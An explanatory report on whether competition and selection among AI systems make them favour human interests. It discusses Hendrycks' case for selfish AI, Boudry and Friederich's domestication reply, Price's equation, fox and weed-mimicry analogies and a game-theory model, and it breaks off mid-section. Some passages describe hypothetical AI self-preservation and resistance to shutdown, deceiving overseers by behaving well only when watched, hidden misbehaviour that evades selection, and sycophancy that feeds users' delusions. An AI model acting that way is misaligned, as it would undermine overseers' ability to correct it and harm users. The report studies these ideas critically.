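# Whether competition among AI systems makes them favour human interests

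## How selection acts on AI systems

People who use AI systems can usually choose among several. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's answers may open another, a company may move its customer-service contract to a cheaper supplier, or an engineer starting a project may download the model that did well on the last one. These choices are an example of *selection*, the process by which some variants become more common because someone or something keeps, copies or imitates them more than others. Writers on AI disagree about whether AI will come to favour people if people keep the systems they like and drop the rest.

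Dogs are friendly because generations of people kept the friendly ones, and a baker who sells bad bread loses customers. These simple examples suggest that competition would make AI systems favour human interests. But selection multiplies whatever gets copied, and people copy many things that do them no good, such as chain letters and smoking.

*Fitness* means how many copies or successors a variant leaves relative to its rivals. A fit AI system is one that is common or soon will be, but it isn't necessarily good. A *selector* is anyone or anything that determines which variants survive, which can be a user, a corporate buyer, a test, a market or, in some cases, another AI system.

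### Butler's machines

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he proposed that "subservience to the use of man" does among machines what natural selection does among animals and plants. Pocket watches had descended from the clocks of the thirteenth century, and he thought clocks might one day go extinct once everybody carried a watch.

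Butler was not reassured by the usefulness of machines, because he thought that as they served people more, people spent more of their time tending them. He expected humans to end up standing to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans. He allowed that this might be comfortable, since people on the whole treat their animals kindly and machines would still need people to repair them and build new ones, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. He granted that machines might one day reproduce without human help, since people would want that, but he thought the prospect very remote. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

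In the preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalls that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865. The novel's chapters on machines develop the same idea, that machines spread because they serve people, and people come to depend on them. This dependence can build up even if each machine is worth having when someone adopts it.

### Three conditions, and what meets them

Butler had an analogy and no way of checking how far it held. A century later the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin supplied one, by reducing Darwin's argument to conditions that mention nothing specific to living things. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves by natural selection while three things are true of it:

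- Its members differ from one another (variation).
- The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).
- Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

Lewontin stressed that selection requires little. Traits can be inherited through genes, other contents of the cell or culture. Resources do not have to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. The same is true of AI models that anyone may download for free, since one model can displace another from common use without taking anything from it.

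In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will make AI systems selfish, and examines how AI meets each condition for selection. AI systems clearly show variation, because developers build many models and customers adapt them to different jobs, often by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on a narrower set of examples. They also clearly show differential reproduction, because people adopt some systems far more than others and rivals imitate the ones that sell.

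AI systems can inherit traits in several ways. The most literal is the copying of *weights*, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts from its weights. Hendrycks points out that a model trained from scratch inherits traits too, because its developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. One AI system can also learn by imitating another.

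In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) took a snapshot of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models, and worked out which of its 1.86 million models descend from which. One family starts with a language model from IBM and has 147 members over five generations. Only two of the IBM model's eighteen direct descendants have descendants of their own. Across the whole repository, models in the same family resemble one another much more than models paired at random.

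That is decent evidence for all three conditions, with two reservations. First, the researchers compared the tags and documents that accompany each model, so related models might resemble each other more or less in behaviour than they do in description. Second, the repository holds only models that their developers chose to publish. The developers of the best-known commercial systems keep the weights private, so outsiders can only guess which earlier models those systems descend from.

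The IBM family also shows that popularity may not pass down reliably, since most of the IBM model's offspring had no offspring of their own. Lewontin's 1970 definition requires fitness to be heritable. His 1985 definition, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, requires offspring to resemble their parents in their traits, which is easier to find.

The conditions for selection can also be met to different degrees. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, call them minimal criteria and list ways in which AI development meets them only loosely. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once, whereas a living species would change in small steps. They also share improvements across lineages, so a model can inherit traits from several lineages, and a popular trait can spread without the model that introduced it. If users like a chatty, flattering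 assistant, rival companies can make their own assistants chatty and flattering within months. Counting which company won the most users wouldn't show that the trait had spread.

Users choose whole AI products, so they select the underlying weights only indirectly. Philosophers of biology distinguish the *replicator*, the thing that gets copied, from the *interactor*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes as the entity that meets the environment as a cohesive whole and on which selection acts directly. With AI, the interactor is a product consisting of weights, instructions, tools, an interface and a price. The replicators are weights, data and design ideas. A user who stays with an assistant because its app is pleasant helps to propagate its weights, even if she has no opinion about them.

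### Where selection happens

An AI system goes through several rounds of selection before a customer sees it and more afterwards, though this report has so far used "the market" to refer to every selector.

| Level | What competes | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|
| Within training | Candidate outputs, saved versions and whole training runs of a model | A score computed automatically or from human ratings |
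| At release | Candidate models inside one company | Tests, and the managers who read the results |
| In the market | Products of rival providers | Users and corporate buyers |
| Among running copies | Agents, instructions and ways of working built on the same model | Operators, and sometimes other AI systems |
| Among developers | Companies and their methods | Customers, investors, suppliers of computing power |

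Training is the least clear case of selection. Most of it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, which looks more like revising a draft than breeding. But sometimes a model produces several answers to the same question, and training makes the kinds that score highly more likely in future. Kinds of answer then compete, and selection is by score.

Selection at different levels can act in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that crowds out the normal particle inside each cell, but a mould with only the mutant dies. Selection among particles favours the mutant while selection among moulds favours the normal type, and the two balance each other. With AI, training might give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance, while hospitals could cancel contracts with suppliers whose models guess. Which form of selection prevails depends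 on the strength and speed of each, and training can adjust a model many thousands of times between contract renewals.

Selection between models can also correct problems that arise when individual models are trained. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) studied this with very small language models and translations of three books. Training a model to predict the next word favours distinguishing two situations only if the training text differs between them. If it doesn't, the model can treat them as the same without doing worse in training, and then fail on a later task where the difference matters. Further training, or selection between models, can restore the distinction if it exposes the models to tasks that depend on it. The result depends on stated assumptions about how lineages vary and inherit, and Dalla Riva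 presents the models as laboratory organisms and does not claim that they simulate commercial systems.

Lewontin remarked in 1970 that biologists had a great deal of theory about selection above and below the level of the individual organism but almost no direct evidence for it. The same caution applies to AI systems. A row in a table shows where selection could act, but how much it acts there has to be measured.

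### The sign of a covariance

The effect of one round of selection can be written in a single line. It goes back to George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London. Give each model a number *z* for some trait, and a growth factor *w* for how much its use multiplies over a period. If every model passes its trait on unchanged, then

**change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average of w**

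Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*. It is positive if models with more of the trait tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. Selection multiplies each model's share of total use by its growth factor divided by the average growth factor. The new average of the trait is therefore the average of *w* × *z* divided by the average of *w*. Subtracting the old average leaves the covariance divided by average fitness.

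Suppose three models that help pupils with essays are equally common at the start. Model A provides a finished essay, model B provides an outline, and model C tells the pupil to redraft. The trait is how much good each model does its users, on some agreed scale, but the growth factors depend on how much each model *pleases* them.

| Model | Benefit to users | Growth factor | Share before | Share after |
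|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 6 | 1.0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 8 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The average benefit starts at 6 and falls to 4 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3 + 8 × 1/6, or 5.33. The equation gives the same answer because the covariance is −0.67 and the average growth factor is 1, so the average falls by 0.67. This happened even though the pupils chose freely among the three products and nobody coerced them or lied to them.

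If the same growth factors hold, the average benefit drops to 4.86 after the second round and 4.56 after the third. The average growth factor rises from 1 in the first round to 1.17 in the second, because the fast-growing model makes up more of the total. A company watching its usage figures would see steady improvement even as the average benefit fell.

If we reverse the growth factors, so that the model that makes pupils redraft spreads faster among them, the average benefit rises from 6 to 6.67. The models and the pupils' freedom to choose are the same as before, and only the sign of the covariance between benefit and growth has changed. The question about AI and people is therefore whether the systems that are better for people also spread faster and, if they do, what keeps it that way.

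Gardner (2020) notes in *Price's equation made clear* that the covariance equals the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the essay example, the slope is −0.25 and the variance is 2.67. If every model on offer does users the same amount of good, the variance is zero, so choosing among them cannot raise the average. Selection acts only on existing models, so the average in the example must stay between 4 and 8 unless somebody builds a new one.

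When people build new models, inheritance is no longer perfect. Gardner's full equation has a second term for *transmission*, which is the average difference between each parent and its offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness. Suppose the makers of all three essay models revise them after the first round, and each revision adds 1 to the benefit. Selection still subtracts 0.67, transmission adds 1, and the average ends at 6.33. The average benefit can therefore rise even when selection lowers it, and the reverse can also happen.

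For AI, the second term in Price's equation, transmission, is probably large. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random copying errors would not produce that, which suggests that people who adapt models tend to change them in the same direction. One such change is thinner documentation. A derived model's *model card*, the document that explains how the model works and what its risks are, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derived models have cards containing wording that marks them as automatically generated. This change in transmission does not show whether selection also favours badly documented models by giving them more descendants. In practice, though, the two terms are hard to separate, because developers decide what to change partly by looking at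 what has sold.

The equation does not predict anything by itself. Some critics have compared it to the old footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the opposition. Gardner accepts that the equation is true by definition, but answers that someone learning the game needs to know what counts as winning. For AI systems, the equation shows which quantity to look at, but finding its value takes evidence about particular selectors and what they can see.

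### Choice, interest, and everyone else

The essay example separated what users choose from what is good for them, which people often confuse. *Human interests* here means what is good for people, including those who aren't customers of any AI company. What is good for users may also differ from what is good for everyone a system affects, so there are three things to track.

The values in the "benefit" column are invented, since no instrument can measure benefit to a user, and outsiders who claim to know a user's interests better than she does have often been wrong. A pupil with a sick parent and an essay due tomorrow may be right to pick model A. Users' choices are evidence of their interests, and often the best available, but they can mislead in a consistent direction, and even a small consistent error is enough to produce a negative covariance.

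One problem is that selectors act on a *proxy*, a visible feature that stands in for what they care about. Hendrycks observes that people are more likely to adopt a product that is useful to them, or one that merely appears useful. Users who cannot tell the difference reward both equally. He also mentions companies that copied TikTok's addictive short clips because the format was succeeding. They responded to what viewers did, and whether viewers were later glad of it did not directly affect the decision to copy.

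How good a proxy is depends on the environment, so a trait's fitness does too. Lewontin reports a test-tube experiment with self-copying RNA molecules in which a mutant resisted a chemical that hinders copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the resistance gave no advantage. Similarly, accuracy may well give an AI system a large advantage where somebody checks its answers, but none otherwise.

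Even a perfect proxy would leave out people who don't choose the model. Often the buyer is not the user, as when a bank picks the chatbot its customers have to talk to. Other people are not party to the transaction at all, and economists call a harm or benefit to them an *externality*. Take the three growth factors in the order that raises average benefit to users, from 6 to 6.67. Suppose the models now write sales messages, and some serve users better because their messages are harder for strangers to ignore. If the three models harm those strangers by 1, 4 and 7, the average harm rises from 4 to 5. That is more than the users gained, so the net benefit falls from 2 to 1.67. The users judged their own interests correctly, but the strangers had no part in the selection, so their losses had no effect on which model grew.

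## Whether selection makes AI selfish or tame

The growth factors in the essay example were invented, and swapping two of them was enough to make selection help the pupils instead of harming them. Hendrycks thinks real competition will mostly favour AI systems that are bad for people. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that people select AI systems much as breeders select dogs, and breeders have mostly got the friendly dogs they wanted. Both sides accept Lewontin's three conditions and agree that AI meets them, but they disagree about what kind of selection this is and what it tends to produce.

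### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks assumes that competition will weaken people's deliberate control over which AI systems spread. He imagines companies handing work to *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. At first, employees check everything an agent does. After months without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, and the company drops them. The company also gives vaguer instructions, requesting a whole campaign where it once wrote a detailed brief for one advertisement, and it gives the agent a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that keep checking everything fall behind. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, so this can happen without anyone wanting the outcome.

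Hendrycks supports the premise with the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could read and explain. The learning systems that replaced this approach do far more, but their makers understand them far less. Hendrycks concludes that competition has led developers to give up safety for performance. The history shows that developers gave up transparency, but not that the newer systems serve people worse. Nobody had the option of a system as capable as today's chatbots and as easy to read as Deep Blue.

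Hendrycks argues that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, such as its weights or design, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, gets into an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this, but flukes that do it leave more offspring. His AI examples include a chatbot that pleads with people not to turn it off and a system that helps build a company so complicated that only AI can run it, both of which make AI harder to remove.

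Hendrycks also gives a reason to expect unscrupulous agents to win. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and sometimes something profitable that the law-abiding one can't. This is a decent argument as long as nobody else reacts to the extra options. But a bank that is liable for what its agent does might well pay more for one that never breaks the law, and then the constraint helps the agent spread.

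Animals often help one another, so Hendrycks has to explain why AI systems would not come to help people in the same way. One reason animals help is kinship. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

***r* × *b* > *c***

where *c* is what the help costs the helper, *b* is what it is worth to the relative, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly how much likelier they are than two random members of the population to share the gene. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between an AI system and a person *r* is zero, and then no benefit to the person is large enough. Two copies of the same model, on the other hand, have an *r* of 1. Hendrycks therefore expects kinship to make AI systems favour one another over people, who are, as he points out,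 much more closely related to cows.

Animals also help when they can expect something back. If the return favour would bring five times what the helper gives up, the helper gains on average as long as the chance of a return is better than one in five. If it would bring only half of what the helper gives up, the helper always loses. Hendrycks thinks that people can offer AI systems a worthwhile return for now, but will have less and less to offer as the systems overtake them. People cooperate with each other and seldom with ravens, because ravens have little to give. He similarly argues that a group of people and AI systems would lose to a group of AI systems alone unless the people added something.

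Hendrycks also considers whether very intelligent systems might discover that they ought to treat people well. That would require moral truths that reason can find and that are good for people, and the systems would have to act on them. He doesn't rule out any of these conditions, but he would not risk humanity on all of them holding.

These arguments about altruism depend more than they seem to on the first premise, that competition takes away people's control over which AI systems are copied. At present people have that control. When a company keeps an assistant because it is helpful, the company reliably reciprocates in the way that matters most for the assistant's fitness. Reciprocity fails only once people have lost most of their control over copying. The whole case therefore depends heavily on the first premise, and the evidence for it is mainly a story about the future and a trend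 towards systems that are harder to understand.

### Two meanings of altruism

In biology, an animal is altruistic if it raises another's reproductive prospects and lowers its own. In ordinary speech, a person is altruistic if she cares about others for their own sake. A mother who loves her child is altruistic in the ordinary sense, but her care is selfish in the biological sense because it spreads her genes. A babysitter who works only for money, and has fewer children of his own because of the long hours, is selfish in the ordinary sense but altruistic in the biological one.

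People might prefer to keep and copy AI systems that seem to care about them. If they do, real care for people would help a system spread, and a biologist would have to call it selfish. Hendrycks's own appendix illustrates this shift in meaning with a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder. She is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because she protects relatives who share it. So even if selection always favours AI that is selfish in the biological sense, it does not necessarily favour AI that is indifferent to people.

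One could answer that a system that only pretends to care has the same advantage as the agent that only avoids getting caught, because it can behave well when watched and cheat otherwise. But such a system has to know that people are selecting it, wait for its chance and deceive them skilfully in the meantime. Less capable systems will get some of this wrong, and people could discard them before their successors get it right. A caring system can also compete hard for as long as it needs to and use what it wins to help people.

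Defining selfishness by its effects is still useful, because a system can harm people without ill will, but the definition is very broad. Hendrycks counts an AI system that automates a task and leaves people jobless as behaving selfishly. By that standard a power loom was selfish, and so is a program that does a household's taxes for a tenth of what an accountant would charge. Some of these things are bad for people on balance and some are good. Selection may well favour selfishness in this broad sense, but the alarming part of Hendrycks's conclusion, in which AI systems deceive people and seize power, holds only if selection favours something much narrower.

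### Breeding instead of wild evolution

Boudry and Friederich find a similar shift in the meaning of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions for it are met whether a hard winter or a dog breeder determines which animals reproduce, but the biological evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from blind selection, where no breeder chooses. They argue that Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI undergoes natural selection, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

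To distinguish the two, they borrow the idea of *Darwinian spaces* from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He places populations along several dimensions instead of asking only whether they evolve by natural selection. These dimensions include how faithfully members copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in design, and how far success depends on a member's own features rather than luck. Populations near one corner of the space, such as wild animals, are *paradigmatic* cases, and others are *marginal*. Empires are marginal because, although some outgrow others, they don't produce offspring at a definite moment. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without mutating, so selection has no new variants to act on.

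Boudry and Friederich place AI a long way from the paradigmatic corner:

| Dimension | Wild animals | AI systems at present |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Mostly accidents in copying and the mixing of genes | Mostly changes that engineers make on purpose |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Small adjustments and entire redesigns |
| Where traits come from | One or two parents | Earlier versions, rivals and published research |
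| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction, with nobody choosing | People with aims and some foresight |

They regard the last row as the most important because, even if variants arose at random, what evolved would depend heavily on whether somebody chose among them with a purpose. Their model for this is *domestication*, which biologists usually define by control of reproduction. Dogs are domesticated because people decide which ones have puppies, while cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. People often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least keep it from breeding. This competition is as ruthless as any in the wild, and it has produced meek animals. In the same sense, AI is thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which models to develop and release.

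Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a "domesticated" AI system can still be dangerous, since some breeders want aggressive dogs and an army may want a lethal AI system. They claim only that selection by people produces what those people want, which is rarely an AI system that seeks power.

Hendrycks anticipated some of this in his appendix. He declines to separate artificial from natural selection, arguing that a developer under pressure from rivals chooses what keeps her in business rather than what she would like best. If she breeds unselfish systems, somebody else can breed selfish ones that sell better. He adds that by the time a system's faults appear, customers may depend on it too heavily to give it up. This is a serious answer, since a dog breeder can be fussy about temperament partly because nobody will bankrupt her for it. But competition puts pressure on developers to build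 what sells, so Hendrycks still has to show that selfish systems would sell.

Boudry and Friederich answer that some industries have become safer while competing hard. Passengers care about not crashing, so airlines compete on their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also say that nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, even counting accidents, although critics once expected rival operators to cut corners and make reactors steadily more dangerous.

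These cases show that competition need not erode safety, but they are weaker evidence that competition improves it. National and international regulators did much to make flying safer. In his summary of the paper for general readers, Boudry attributes the nuclear industry's record mainly to public fear of radiation, apart from the safety of the technology itself, and he thinks the resulting rules are now excessive. Plane crashes are also hard to miss, so passengers can punish an airline for one, whereas users can't punish a chatbot for slightly bad advice if they never discover it was bad.

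Boudry and Friederich point out two further differences between AI and reactors. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list the ways it might fail, as they can with a reactor. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand AI models. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked, even if their potatoes sometimes turned poisonous. They say opacity may make AI systems dangerous but gives no reason to expect selfish ones. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about whether competition will make AI good for people, because a system can harm people without being selfish, as a poisonous potato can.

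### Useful, obedient and flattering

If buyers shape AI as breeders shape animals, we should be able to predict how AI will develop from what buyers want. The economist Tyler Cowen takes this approach in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. When a customer is happy with a model and buys the next version, her money pays for more models like it. This rewards usefulness and also *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear, and Cowen says that both already show up in the data. He thinks armies, which also buy AI, value effectiveness and, to an extreme degree, obedience, so military models should become obedient. The danger then comes from wicked or badly mistaken people giving the orders. Cowen calls the pressures on AI "relatively benign" overall, and suggests that a large consumer market might counterbalance the military one.

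His title refers to a puzzle about human mating. Some women may prefer men who will sleep around, and this preference can survive even though such men are bad for them, because their sons may sleep around too and spread their mothers' genes. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI, and he is right that a chatbot doesn't pass its user's tastes on to her children. But a trait can spread even if it harms the people who choose it, as long as they like it, whatever the reason they like it. The pupils who chose finished essays did worse, although inheritance played no part.

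Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Cowen. He traces values to the need of living things to keep rebuilding themselves or die. Evolution has given animals drives and senses that steer them towards food and away from poison. A language model produces answers instead of rebuilding itself, and people keep its power supply running. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive to survive or dominate. Since users select AI for its usefulness, he expects it to become submissive and sycophantic, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts.

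Even a system selected purely for getting things done may have a reason to stay switched on, because it can't get them done otherwise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave this argument out of their paper because it doesn't depend on evolution. Heylighen argues that it presupposes a kind of all-purpose calculation that no real computer could perform. But a system doesn't need to calculate everything to predict that an interruption will stop it finishing a task.

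His account of animal senses is more useful for understanding flattery. He describes taste as a stand-in for natural selection, because an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being killed by it. Taste sometimes fails, as when a poisonous fruit is sweet, but animals whose taste systematically misleads them die out, and the errors shrink over many generations. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, by contrast, harms the user rather than itself. Heylighen mentions people who became paranoid or killed themselves after such conversations. Nothing happens to the chatbot unless somebody traces the harm to it and acts. Companies do act when a case becomes a scandal, as Boudry notes, but a pleasant chatbot that makes thousands of people slightly more foolish won't cause one.

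### What happened to the foxes

The argument from breeding assumes that selection for friendliness works. The best-known test began in the Soviet Union in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to repeat the domestication of the dog in silver foxes. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Only foxes that behaved affectionately towards an experimenter, for example by whining and wagging their tails, could breed. These were about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females in each generation. The researchers occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

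According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the original foxes reacted with fear or aggression when a person reached towards them with a gloved hand, though a few were calmer and more curious. Within six generations some of their descendants were licking the experimenters' hands and whining when people left.

A rough calculation shows why this could happen so fast. Suppose tameness follows a bell curve. The tamest 5 percent of males then average about 2.06 standard deviations above the male mean, and the tamest 20 percent of females about 1.40 above the female mean. If only these foxes breed, the parents of the next generation are on average 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. If cubs inherit 30 percent of that lead, which is a guess, the population shifts by about half a standard deviation per generation. After six generations, the average fox would be tamer than all but about one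 in a thousand of the founders.

If the researchers had instead only stopped the least tame tenth from breeding, the parents would have been less than 0.2 standard deviations above average in tameness, and the same change would have taken about nine times as long. Much of the selection that people hope will keep AI friendly is similarly weak. A company withdraws a model that has embarrassed it, or customers abandon a chatbot that has insulted them, but nearly all other models stay in use. If another trait, such as low price, sharply raises a model's sales, selection for that trait could easily outweigh weak selection against bad behaviour.

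Belyaev's foxes also had a head start. They came from a Canadian farmed population whose keepers, according to *Being a Dog*, had already selected for docility over more than 50 generations. AI developers may have a head start too, because language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of kindness, though also plenty of deceit.

As the foxes became tamer over the years, they also acquired floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, and their stress hormones fell. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) explains that Belyaev expected changes of this kind. Behaviour depends on hormones and brain chemistry, so he thought selecting for tameness would alter both, and with them the way the animals develop. Biologists dispute how much of the change came from his experiment, partly because of the foxes' history on farms. Either way, selecting an AI system for one trait, such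 as agreeableness, may also produce others that the person selecting didn't intend or think to check.

*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that domestication mostly changes how readily animals show a behaviour and leaves the underlying motives in place. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans, the birds became calmer but remained just as keen to perch and bathe in dust. Boudry concedes that after thousands of years of domestication, dogs still bite and livestock still fight for their lives. He doubts that the comparison applies to AI, because an AI system has no wild ancestor whose instincts it could keep. He may be right, but then the animals provide little evidence either way about how thoroughly selection would tame an AI system.

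### Weeds that look like rice

Breeders get the traits they select for, but they can select only for traits they can see. Farmers have been testing this limit for about a thousand years. Darwin remarked in *On the Origin of Species* that people can act only on external and visible characters, whereas nature can act on every internal organ. Boudry and Friederich quote the passage but give this part little attention.

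Farmers in Asia traditionally weeded their rice fields by hand. They easily spotted and removed any barnyard grass, a common weed, that stuck out, the biologist Kenneth Olsen explains in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* (2019). They missed the plants that looked like rice, and those set seed. Olsen and colleagues in China compared the genomes of barnyard grass plants that mimic rice with those of plants that don't. The mimics descend from ordinary barnyard grass of the Yangtze region and became distinct about 1,000 years ago. As seedlings, they hold their shoots close together and upright, as rice does. The regions of the genome that selection changed contain 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape.

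Biologists call this *Vavilovian mimicry*, after the Russian plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives another example, false flax, which has come to match cultivated flax in looks, seed size and ripening time. Farmers trying to get rid of weeds ended up making them harder to find. The same review treats crops as the intended result of human selection and weeds as the unintended one.

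Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever AI system might realise that people are selecting against selfishness, and hide its own. They answer that a system with this motive must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it has to prove. They add that for the deception to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding. But barnyard grass had no motive to hide, and its mimicry arose because farmers responded by weeding. Similarly, an AI developer who discards every model that visibly misbehaves could end up with models whose misbehaviour is hard to see, even though the models had no intention of deceiving her.

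Selection for imitation can produce something useful. Rye seems to have begun as a weed in fields of wheat and barley, where the plants that looked most like the crop escaped removal. Over time it acquired the traits farmers wanted from wheat, including large grains that stay on the stalk until harvest, and people started to grow it on purpose. Barnyard grass, by contrast, came to resemble only the crop's seedlings. Whether selection for the appearance of helpfulness produces a helpful AI system depends on how hard it is to look helpful without being so, which must vary a great deal from task to task. For example, code that passes a thorough set of tests is probably good, but advice can sound excellent and still be wrong.

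### What a breeder needs

Human selection made Belyaev's foxes friendlier and the weeds in rice fields harder to spot. Belyaev could see the trait he wanted, controlled which foxes reproduced, and had an interest in the result. The rice farmers also had an interest in the result, but they could not reliably tell the weeds from the rice or control which weeds reproduced.

| Case | What the selector sees | Who controls reproduction | Whose wishes count | Result |
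|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm foxes | Behaviour towards people | The experimenters | The experimenters' | Tame foxes |
| Fighting dogs | Aggression | The breeders | The owners' | Dogs that can endanger other people |
| Barnyard grass | The look of a seedling | Nobody, since the grass seeds itself | The farmers' | A weed that resembles rice |
| Chatbots | Tone and convenience, and sometimes accuracy | Developers, who follow their sales | Users', buyers' and developers' | Depends on the product |

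An interest in the result is the easiest of these to find, because hardly anyone wants an AI system that will turn on its owner. Boudry says this is true of states as well as customers. A hostile government may want killer robots, but not robots that kill their makers. This protects owners, but not the people the robots are aimed at or the strangers who received the sales messages in the earlier example. Even a perfectly tame system can harm people its owner is indifferent to.

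Control of reproduction is harder to judge. The farm foxes had one breeder, Belyaev, whereas AI has many competing developers, and none of them can stop the others from releasing something worse. Users have even less control, since each decides only on her own subscription. Their choices are closer to what Darwin called *unconscious selection*, which falls between deliberate breeding and natural selection. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best and unintentionally change the breed over time. Customers choosing a chatbot likewise get more of what they like, but none of them is monitoring how the systems are changing overall.

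Developers choose which models to copy, but they don't control every trait in those models. If a model writes good code but subtly overstates its confidence, developers copy it for the code and spread the overconfidence too. For that trait, they are in the same position as the farmers, even though a model can't seed itself.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would become *feral*, like a domestic animal that has escaped and chooses its own mates, if they began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. In that case they expect the same results as Hendrycks, including systems that resist being switched off. They therefore want people to keep control over which systems get copied. Even without that control, they doubt that a highly intelligent AI system would submit to blind evolution, since it could plan its own successors. The AI system,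 rather than people, would then direct selection with foresight, and would do so in its own interests.

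## How competition between biased providers can serve the user

Like the pupils in the essay example, users can choose only among the AI models on offer. What happens to users therefore depends partly on what companies choose to build, and companies have their own aims.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, competition leads companies with different biases to offer a user something almost as good as a model built purely in her interest, even when each company's aims conflict with hers. They first released the paper in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

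The argument comes from game theory rather than evolution. The companies look ahead and choose their models deliberately, and the theorems describe the *equilibria* of these choices, where no company gains by changing only its own behaviour.

### The game

Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults AI models about which treatment to prescribe. Each model comes from a *provider*, a company that would like patients to recover but also has ties to a particular drug maker and would like doctors to prescribe that maker's drug. The game runs in four steps:

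1. Each provider commits to how its model will converse, that is, to what the model will reply at any point in any conversation. In practice, it trains a model, fixes the weights and releases it.
2. The doctor learns how each model behaves and works out the best way to use them.
3. A patient arrives. The doctor knows some things about the case, perhaps from an examination, and the models know others.
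4. The doctor talks to the models and prescribes something. She and all the providers then receive payoffs, which depend on what she prescribed and on the facts of the case.

In this game, a provider's payoff does not depend on whose model the doctor used. A drug maker profits when the doctor prescribes its drug, whichever model the doctor used, and nobody pays for the advice itself. This is an unusual way to model a market.

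### Biases that cancel out

The theorems rest on the *market alignment condition*. It requires that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's own payoff. More exactly, there must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

**| *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε**

for every action *a* the user might take and every state of the world *y*. Here *u* is the user's payoff, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the payoffs of the *k* providers, and ε (epsilon) is the largest error that the average makes anywhere. Nobody has to know the weights. They only have to exist.

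If every relevant drug maker has a model on the market, the doctor's case meets the condition exactly. A prescription for one company's drug is a lost sale for the others, so the biases cancel in the average and leave only the wish for patients to recover. The biases don't have to be equally strong, because the average can be weighted. If one provider favours its drug twice as strongly as its only rival does, giving that provider half the rival's weight cancels the two biases.

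Under this condition, Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which differ in how the user behaves.

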